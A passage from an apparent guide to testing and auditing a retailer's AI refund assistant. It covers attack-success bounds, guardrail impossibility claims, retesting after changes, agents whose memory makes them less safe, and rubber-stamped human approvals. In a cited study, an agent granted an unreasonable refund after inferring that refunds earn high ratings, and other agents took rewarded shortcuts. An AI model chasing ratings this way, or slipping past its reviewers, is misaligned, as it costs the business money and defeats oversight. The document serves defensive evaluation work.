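The sensitivity is an estimate. If the judge recognises 16 of 20 known successes, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 60%, and the bound would then be 0.83%. The 20 examples also need to resemble the successes that matter, such as a polite reply that contains somebody's address. The formula sometimes returns a negative rate, which suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong. A judge with a specificity of 99% should raise about six false alarms in 600 attempts, so if it reports none, its specificity in this test was probably higher than 99%.

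The retailer can avoid much of this for refunds, because the payment ledger shows whether money left the account. Someone still has to decide whether the policy allowed each payment, and people make mistakes there too.

### Vassilev's theorem

More attempts and better grading lower the bound but never bring it to zero. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST makes the stronger claim that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. He bases his argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth.

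Vassilev considers a policy that blocks some prompts and allows others. He represents the guardrails as a "checker", a procedure that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof establishes it. According to his Theorem 2, for every checker there is some truth related to the blocked prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it is given. The truth he uses concerns a text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. A program of a few words can print "refund me" a million times, but the shortest program that prints a million random characters has to contain nearly all of them.

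The proof follows a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that it should also block.
2. Choose a whole number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
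4. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
5. The search program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part has a million bits and n is two million, the program has about 1,000,021 bits.
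6. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never stops. For large n, the checker cannot prove the statement for any of the prompts of which it is true.

This reasoning holds if a program can list the blocked prompts and the checker never accepts a false statement. It shows that a fixed checker cannot prove that certain blocked prompts have no short program.

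### Whether a harmful prompt must get through

Vassilev's conclusion that there are adversarial prompts that "will evade any policy" does not follow from Theorem 2. NIST drew the same conclusion in a statement on 9 June 2026, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported it to the industry. The prompt x in the proof comes from the set that the policy already blocks, and a filter can block x without determining the length of the shortest program for x. For example, a filter that rejects every message containing "ignore your instructions" rejects a long random message with those words as easily as a short one.

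Theorem 2 does not imply that every filter lets some harmful prompt through. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful prompt through, yet the theorem applies to it because it blocks infinitely many prompts. For this filter, the theorem means only that any given checker will be unable to prove some truths about program length.

The same is true of filters with some practical use. The retailer could replace free text with a menu of 40 fixed requests and reject everything else. The theorem would still apply to the rejected prompts, but that would be no reason to think any of the 40 requests was harmful, and testers could examine all 40.

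Vassilev could reply that a useful guardrail has to let ordinary customers write what they like. That requirement is reasonable for most applications, but Theorem 2 does not include it. Adding it changes the question to whether a filter can block everything harmful while passing everything harmless.

Vassilev's Theorem 3 is meant to cover real models, which accept prompts of limited length, but its proof has an additional fault. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for all the blocked prompts, yet Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker cannot prove it. A checker that works properly would not prove a false statement, so this case does not support the theorem.

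Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal by early December 2026. One follow-up, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), credits Vassilev's work as a key inspiration and makes a similar unsupported inference. Hasan shows that, for large n, a formal verifier cannot prove the combined statement that a case complies with a policy and has a complexity above n. He infers that the verifier cannot certify every complex case that complies. But if every case satisfies the policy, the verifier can trivially certify compliance and fails only on the part about complexity. Even if the inference held, it would show that some safe cases lack a certificate, not that harmful ones get through.

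### What can be proved about filters

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter on a model's outputs exact if it blocks every output that a policy forbids and passes all others. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every text whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do damage when run does not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

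Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, its owner could list them in a table, correct them and obtain an exact filter. The mistakes can all be of one kind, however, so a sound filter, which lets no harmful text through, can still exist if it blocks infinitely many permitted texts. The owner can therefore still choose between letting harmful text through and refusing harmless text. The result also doesn't set a minimum for the average error, so a filter with infinitely many possible mistakes might make only one mistake in a million conversations.

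Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it may run. One example program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. It passed every test, at lengths from ten to a million steps, but these tests cannot show what it would do later. In general, watching a program can confirm a violation, but no finite set of checkable rules can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one.

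Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. The difficulty rarely arose with the random programs but always arose with the hostile ones. His setting is very different from a refund desk, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust a low error rate measured on ordinary traffic.

Amer and colleagues advise the owner of a rule that depends on a text's meaning or effect to state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and a specified adversary. The retailer's claim of fewer than 1% includes a rate but does not yet specify the adversary. A first version could be "customers with ten tries each, who may use any of the four routes". Exact enforcement may be possible where a system can observe and stop every action. For example, the payment tool can reject every refund above $200 without interpreting any text.

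### Vassilev's practical advice

In NIST's statement, Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating guardrails against those prompts, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He aims to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford.

In experiments, newly developed attacks succeeded far more often than older ones, which is enough to justify continued searching without the theorem. A proof that some harmful prompt always exists would add little, because the retailer would still not know how hard that prompt was to find or how much it would cost the business.

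If 0.5% of attempts succeed and the maximum refund is $200, an attacker earns at most $1 per attempt on average. A person typing messages by hand would probably give up, but a script might make each attempt for a few cents. The retailer can make attacks more expensive by requiring a real order on the customer's own account and limiting the number of tries. It also has to act quickly once an attack works, because the same prompt may keep working and other people can copy it.

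The advice is weaker on how much searching is enough. If the retailer faces ten attacks a day at a success rate of 0.5%, it loses at most $3,650 a year, which would not justify a permanent red team. The same rate might justify one at a bank with larger payments. The retailer would probably do better to spend first on limiting payments and attempts. Updates also add testing costs, because the 600 clean attempts apply only to the assistant as it was before the update.

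## Changes after release and when to test again

The 600 clean attempts cover one configuration of the refund assistant and the attacks its testers knew at the time. When either changes, some earlier results become stale, meaning they no longer support a claim about the assistant in use. Few changes affect every result. For example, after a model update, the payment tool still rejects a $201 refund, but nobody knows how the new model will treat a false damage claim. The retailer can save work by identifying which earlier results depended on the part that changed.

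In the table below, "the full set" means the 600 attempts plus the legitimate claims.

| Change | Evidence it makes stale | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | Every result that depended on the model's output, and the judge's error rates if the judge uses the same model | The full set, and a fresh human check of the judge |
| Fine-tuning | The same results, including those on subjects outside the training data | The full set, and tests of disclosure and other harms |
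| Edited instructions | Results on all four attack routes, and the rate of wrongful refusals | The full set |
| New documents | Results for the document route, and for any claim that the new text governs | The 150 document attempts, access checks on the search component, and the affected legitimate claims |
| New tools | The map of permissions, the estimate of the largest loss, and the model's choices among tools | A new map, direct tests of the tool's limits, attacks that combine it with older tools, and the full set |
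| Growing memory | Results obtained with an empty or smaller memory | The full set with a copy of the live memory, and again with the memory off |
| Stronger attackers | Results from fixed attack sets and past penetration tests, and assumptions about the cost and number of attempts | New adaptive red teaming and a new penetration test |

### Changes that somebody makes

A supplier's update can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even for the better. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that sought help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures don't measure resistance to refund fraud, and a model that refuses more attackers may also refuse more honest customers. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carried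 out new rounds of automated red teaming. The retailer also needs to do both, because rerunning old attacks alone would miss new faults.

Fine-tuning needs an equally broad retest because its effects can extend well beyond what the training covered. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained themselves on problems they had generated, mostly in coding. All of them became less safe on general safety tests, and the paper reports a decline even where the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level. A retailer that fine-tunes on last year's refund decisions would be using a different method, so the size of the effect may differ, but retesting only refunds would still be unwise.

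Instructions are the easiest part to edit, so people are tempted to skip the test. Badagi and colleagues recommend treating prompts like program code, storing each version and testing after every edit. Changes to documents usually need a narrower test. If an employee corrects the returns period in one policy, it is probably enough to rerun the 150 attempts through policy documents and recheck the claims that depend on that period. A new source, such as a feed of product reviews, gives attackers a new route and should be added to the map.

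New tools can create risks when combined with old ones. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant change delivery addresses. An attacker could redirect a parcel, receive it, and then claim a refund because it never reached the original address. The $200 limit still works, but the order record is no longer reliable evidence of where the parcel went.

Some agents also write their own tools or fetch them from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often did so 7.3% of the time. When the researchers told it to judge the code's safety first, it still refused only 69% of the time. A company should therefore have its security staff examine outside code before an agent may use it.

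Badagi and colleagues propose evaluating the application after every change to its code, model version or prompt, and also between these changes. The evaluations in between matter most for detecting changes in the application's memory and in attackers' behavior, since both can change without any employee doing anything.

### Memory built from harmless tasks

The clearest evidence on memory comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), a study of agents that store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve relevant ones for new tasks, while the model's weights stay fixed.

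In the main experiment, the researchers built a memory from ordinary tasks. For web agents, they used 812 tasks on imitation shopping sites, forums and similar pages. For simulated household robots, they used 269 harmless chores. The agent condensed these tasks into reusable workflows, and the researchers then froze the memory. They gave seven models a separate set of harmful tasks, with and without the memory. In the runs with memory, the agent could retrieve three stored items at each step. GPT-4o graded the results.

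The attack success rate here is the share of harmful tasks the agent carried out. BrowserART contains 100 harmful browser tasks. The researchers also used 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives the rates as percentages, before and after the agent had its memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
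|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, and chance is a poor explanation for that, even though the comparisons are not independent because the models faced the same tasks. Claude's increase on BrowserART was six tasks in 100, which could easily be chance on its own.

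In tests of agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked, attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%. Retrieving more stored items at a time made the agents less safe, even though every item was harmless.

### Why harmless memories had this effect

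Longer prompts can make models perform worse, so the extra length might have caused the decline. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. In the version of the experiment where the memory kept growing, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with memory and to 38% with the longer instructions. Claude's rose from 17% to 22% with memory and stayed at 17% with the longer instructions. The other three models in the comparison followed the same pattern.

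This control makes length an unlikely cause, but the longer text also added clarifications and constraints to the agent's original instructions, which might have made the agents more careful. On the household tasks, Claude's rate was 26.8% with the longer instructions, down from 30.1% originally. Filler text unrelated to the agent's behavior would have made a cleaner comparison.

The researchers think this happens because the memories describe how to finish tasks but contain almost nothing about when to decline them. Three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory either described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something, or supplied a general procedure, such as opening a container and placing an object inside.

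In the remaining cases, the memory only helped the agent write its plan in the required format. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude on the household tasks. The agent had apparently seemed safe before because its output was malformed, so part of the measured decline in safety was a gain in competence. This makes little difference to people affected by the result, but it matters for the diagnosis because the agent had not become less cautious in these cases.

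If memories of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act, memories of refusals might offset that effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the added memories showed the agent carrying out those tasks, attack success kept rising. When they included refusals, the rise was much smaller, but the agent also completed noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. This over-refusal is the reason to rerun the legitimate claims whenever anyone changes what the refund assistant remembers.

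### The 2025 "misevolution" study

Shao and colleagues had already found a larger effect in a single coding agent. They studied "misevolution", their term for unintended harmful change in a self-improving agent, in models, memory, tools and workflows. Their agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and storing strategies. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell by more than twice as much as successful attacks rose, so a tester would have overstated the damage by counting only refusals, or missed much of the change in behaviour by counting only successful attacks.

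Their customer service experiment is closer to the refund assistant. An agent with a memory of past conversations and customer ratings went through 100 simulated conversations, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour was stable until the 60th conversation and then became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure a rate well, and this was one run with one model. But it shows that memory can make an agent less safe abruptly, after a single bad case, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly saw an early rise followed by a plateau.

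In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, choosing histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. Several leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of these cases, and none did so without the memory. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, and lowered the coding agent's attack success from 20.6% to 13.1%. The instruction is easy enough to add to be worthwhile, but an organisation that adds it still needs to retest.

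Zhao and colleagues provide the better evidence that memory itself causes the decline, because they compared seven models and controlled for length. Shao and colleagues cover more kinds of change and include the effect of customer feedback. Neither study covers newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may decline more or less. Most of the tasks in the two studies also involved openly harmful requests, whereas in refund fraud the request would be proper if the customer's claims were true.

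### The refund assistant after three months

Suppose the retailer repeats its 600 attempts after three months, using a copy of the live memory, and nine now obtain an improper refund, where none did before. The notes have only fixed fields, so attackers cannot have written instructions in them. But the fields record the type of claim, the action taken and the customer's rating, and customers who receive refunds tend to give high ratings. The assistant may have learned that refunds lead to high ratings, as the agent in the service experiment did.

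The new attack success rate is 9/600, or 1.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.69% to 2.83%. Because the interval includes 1%, the test does not prove that the assistant exceeds the retailer's limit. If the true rate were exactly 1%, nine or more successes would occur about 15% of the time. The test also does not support the retailer's claim that the rate is below 1%.

Whether the assistant has become worse is a separate question, and here the evidence is stronger. If nothing had changed, each of the nine successes would have been equally likely to fall in either round. The probability that all nine fall in the second is

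C(600, 9) / C(1200, 9) ≈ 0.0019

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is slightly less than the probability of nine heads in nine coin tosses, which is 1 in 512. Allowing for an equally extreme difference in the other direction doubles the figure to 0.0038. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. An approximate method for differences between rates puts the increase between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points.

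Fisher's test treats the two rounds as separate samples. If the testers reused the same 600 prompts, they should compare each prompt's results across the two rounds. Nine prompts changed from failure to success and none changed the other way, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.0039. The two methods agree closely here, but they can differ when some attacks stop working while others start.

As with the 3/n bound, related attempts weaken the result. If the 600 prompts are 30 ideas in 20 wordings each, the testers should count the ideas that began to succeed. Nine ideas with one success each still give a p-value of 0.0039. If the successes come from three ideas, the p-value is 0.25, and if they all come from one, the comparison gives almost no evidence of a general decline. That one idea would still need a fix, because an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly.

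The test also does not identify the cause. The supplier may have changed the model during the three months, or an employee may have edited a policy. The retailer can repeat the 600 attempts with the memory empty and everything else the same, alternating them with attempts that use the existing memory so that an unannounced update affects both equally. If the successes disappear when the memory is empty, the memory is at least part of the cause. If about nine attempts still succeed, the retailer should look for another cause, starting with the model version.

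If the memory caused the problem, the simplest repair is to delete the ratings and remove notes on claims that nobody checked. The retailer could also store notes on refused claims, but it would then have to watch for over-refusal. Either repair requires another full test.

### How large and how frequent a retest should be

A smaller test would have cost less but might have missed the problem. At a true rate of 1.5%, 100 attempts would produce no successes 22% of the time, and 200 attempts would produce none 5% of the time. Running 200 attempts is still a reasonable way to check for problems between full tests. However, an assistant with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce at least one success in 200 attempts 63% of the time, so a success should lead to a full test before anyone concludes that the assistant has become unsafe.

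The cost of finding a problem late is a rough guide to how often to test. The assistant faces about 900 attacks in three months. If 1.5% had succeeded from the first day, the retailer would have paid 13 or 14 improper refunds, worth at most $2,700. Quarterly tests look adequate for that sum, but not for a bank whose assistant can transfer $50,000. Elapsed time is also a crude measure of change, because an assistant that saves thousands of notes a day may change more in a week than one that saves few does in a year. The retailer could instead test after a set number of new notes, or on a fixed date if that comes first. Some organisations go further and let evidence expire automatically.

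### When only the attackers change

An application that hasn't changed can still become easier to break as attackers gain access to more capable AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, demonstrated this with a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the range, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help.

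*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound also applies when every run succeeds, so 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate for this network and these conditions.

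The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, but they do show how quickly a reassuring test result can become outdated. A company that had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no way in, and could not have used that result to predict what the next model could do.

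Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on other tests. In one set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the "hard" problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%, although neither solved any in the harder "elite" group. Constantin reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer, which suggests that forecasts of when attackers will improve are a poor basis for setting retest dates.

Most attackers do not have the strongest models with the safeguards removed, but they may soon have something comparable. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months, and more recent tests found a smaller gap. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on an older, 32-step range and about four months on cyber tasks more generally. AISI cautions that the earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will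 match the latest jumps in capability. Costs are also falling. A long test on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model was not necessarily as capable.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. For most companies, fixing known faults quickly is therefore more urgent than preparing for wholly new techniques. But annual penetration tests look too infrequent when freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

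Zero Energy tests attacks on networks, so it is more relevant to the retailer's payment service and staff accounts than to false refund claims. Easier automation affects those claims by allowing more attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, a person who tries 50 times has a 22% chance of an improper refund, but a script that tries 200 times has a 63% chance. The assistant and its attack success rate have not changed, but the assumption about how many times an attacker will try is out of date. A limit on attempts per customer only helps if attackers cannot easily open new accounts.

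### Change plans approved in advance

Requiring a full review for every change would discourage companies from improving their products or reporting changes. Medical device regulation in the United States avoids this by letting the regulator authorise some changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

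The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications**, specific enough for the FDA to assess them, such as retraining on images from a new brand of scanner.
- **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain, test and release each change, with the results that the new version has to achieve.
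- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The device must stay within its intended use, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to turn software that detects fractures into software that detects tumours. The arrangement suits changes that a manufacturer designs itself, but it fits an application built on someone else's model less well, because the retailer cannot describe in advance what its supplier will change. The retailer can still specify in advance the test that any new version has to pass.

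The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Advance approval may then mean only that the provider has approved its own plan, which is a much weaker check than FDA review.

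Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later decisions. Providers must also address any loops that remain. The refund assistant's notes form such a loop. The Act does not settle whether a growing memory counts as learning when the weights stay fixed, but its recitals describe adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system to change while in use, which seems broad enough to include memory.

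Article 72 adds post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan, to check that it still complies. This covers unplanned changes, which the provisions on predetermined changes cannot. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules applied from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a provider should check the consolidated text for the date that applies. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the retailer can still monitor it the same way.

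The retailer's own plan could let employees correct policy documents once the assistant passes the 150 document attempts and the tests on affected legitimate claims. A new model version could go live if no more than one of the 600 attempts succeeds, since one success keeps the upper bound on the success rate below 1%. A version with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test about four times in five, so the retailer may prefer a larger test that rejects fewer acceptable versions. The plan could also limit how many new notes the assistant may store before the next full test. Any tool that can move money or change an order would fall outside the plan and need a new decision.

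## Checking that policies and processes are followed

Under the retailer's change plan, an employee may publish a corrected policy document once the assistant has passed the 150 document attempts. The plan protects the assistant only if staff run those attempts, read the result and hold the document back after a failure. Attacking the assistant cannot show whether they do this, so the retailer also has to check its own people and procedures.

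### Policy, design and operation

A policy is a rule that someone with authority has approved. A control is well designed if it would carry out the policy when everyone uses it as intended. It operates effectively if it did carry out the policy over a given period. The policy, the design and the operation can each fail on their own, so auditors check them separately.

Suppose the retailer's policy reads: "The assistant may refund up to $200. Only the head of payments may change this limit, with the finance director's approval." The payment tool rejects any refund request above a stored limit. The settings system accepts a new limit only from the head of payments, and only after the finance director confirms it.

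| Level | Question | Evidence | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Who may change the limit? | The approved rule, and an interview with the person it names | That person left the company in March |
| Design | Would the system enforce the rule? | The tool's code, the list of accounts that can edit the figure, and a rejected test request for $201 | Any developer can edit the figure |
| Operation | Did the rule hold last quarter? | The payment ledger, the log of changes to the limit, and the approval for each change | Somebody raised the limit for a busy weekend without approval |

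Suppose the log shows a limit of $500 from one Friday to the following Monday, and the ledger shows 12 refunds between $200 and $500. Whether the control failed depends on whether the retailer documented an approved exception to its policy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) that such an exception have a justification, an expiry date and a reviewer's sign-off. If the retailer has this record, its staff followed the policy, although they took a larger risk than the security tests covered. If it doesn't, the control failed, even if all 12 customers were entitled to their refunds.

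A ledger with no payment above $200 is limited evidence that the limit is enforced, because the assistant may never have requested more. Rejected requests in the log show that it did request more and was refused. The auditor should also compare the ledger's total with the bank statement, since checks based on the ledger would miss any payment not recorded there.

### Seven processes to check

For many controls, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors interview the people responsible, obtain the full set of records, confirm that it is complete, and then inspect a sample. The table applies this approach to the refund assistant, with frequencies that suit small payments. In Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, "regularly" means anything from continuously for high risks to annually for low ones, so a bank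 would need shorter intervals.

| Process | Evidence | Frequency | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and change approval | A list of everyone who can change the assistant, and an approval for every change | Changes daily, by program; access quarterly | A former team member keeps access |
| Supplier notices | The time from each notice to a completed retest | After each notice; contract yearly | Notices go to an unread mailbox |
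| Data and memory handling | A search for notes that staff should have deleted | Monthly | Old notes survive in a test copy |
| Staff review of outputs | The share of planted false cases that reviewers catch | Monthly | Reviewers approve everything |
| Vulnerability repair | Dates of discovery, repair and retest | Monthly | Staff close a case without retesting |
| Incident response | A timed exercise | Twice a year | The employee on duty cannot stop payments |
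| Independence of testers | The contract, and a list of every test run | Each campaign | Developers choose the attacks on their own work |

The list of who can change the assistant should include people and programs that are easy to forget. The Cloud Security Alliance mentions customer support staff with access to settings, and programs that release new versions automatically. The retailer also has to include every employee who can edit a policy document. An auditor should take the list from the access system, because a manager may name only the people who ought to have access. The attackers who robbed Binance abused an overly broad permission, which is the kind of fault an access review can find.

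ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires companies to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. It only recommends that developers help customers prepare for changes, for instance with early access and numbered versions. A retailer that adopts the standard therefore has to test a new model but may get no warning of it. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends putting change management, incident communication and a right to audit into the supplier's contract, but a small retailer may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large AI company. It can still choose a numbered version where the supplier offers one, and have a program check which version answered each request.

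**Data and memory.** The retailer should set a retention period for each kind of record and log the deletions. A deletion log shows only that the deletion program ran, so an auditor should also search for a sample of expired cases. Copies need particular attention because the retailer's three-month retest used a copy of the live memory, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects companies to get the data owner's authorisation before using live data in tests.

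**Vulnerability repair.** The Cloud Security Alliance calls for searching for vulnerabilities at least monthly and updating detection tools weekly, and gives 15 days as an example deadline for critical repairs. Average repair times can mislead if they leave out unfinished work. A company that fixes nine easy faults in ten days each and leaves the tenth open for a year can report an average of ten days. No ready-made patch exists for a successful attack on a model, so the case should stay open until testers have rerun the full set of tests.

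**Incident response.** ETSI requires companies to test their incident plans. For the refund assistant, a manager could tell staff without warning that a working attack is spreading, and time how long they take to stop payments in a test copy. An employee may recognise the problem within minutes but find that only a developer who is on holiday can switch off the payment tool.

**Independence of testers.** ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) bars certifiers from advising the companies they certify about AI management or doing those companies' internal audits, even under another name. ETSI only recommends independent security testers, while the Cloud Security Alliance expects independent third parties to do penetration testing. An outside firm is not fully independent if the retailer decides which routes the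 firm may attack, or if the retailer repeats the test and reports only the best run.

### When approval becomes a formality

After the first round of security tests, the retailer added code that rejects any damage report an employee has not confirmed. The records may show a confirmation for every accepted report, but that is poor evidence that anybody examined the reports.

The largest study to measure this problem concerns Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.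 An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so employees protecting their own company's money may do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

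In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests people examine one substantial decision more closely than a long series of small ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found more careful behaviour in a shorter task. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. Of these 34 people, 88% allowed an unrequested call to an airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

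Another 35 participants first wrote general rules for the assistant, and blocked only 40% of excessive actions. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, but they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so reviewers' confidence in their oversight is weak evidence that it works.

The way an approval request describes an action also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make the command's effect clear. A request for the retailer's employee to "confirm report 48213" has the same fault. The screen should show the photograph, the amount and the customer's earlier claims.

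Attackers may try to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). For example, someone planning to submit a false claim could first flood the queue with plausible reports.

The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch false reports by planting some in the ordinary queue and blocking any payment on them. If it plants 40 in a month and employees reject 14, the catch rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 52%. This would change how to interpret an earlier security result. If the testers' 150 attempts through damage reports never reached an employee, their failure shows only that the code rejects unconfirmed reports. An attacker's report reaches an employee, who on this evidence would confirm it about two times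 in three.

### What the standards require

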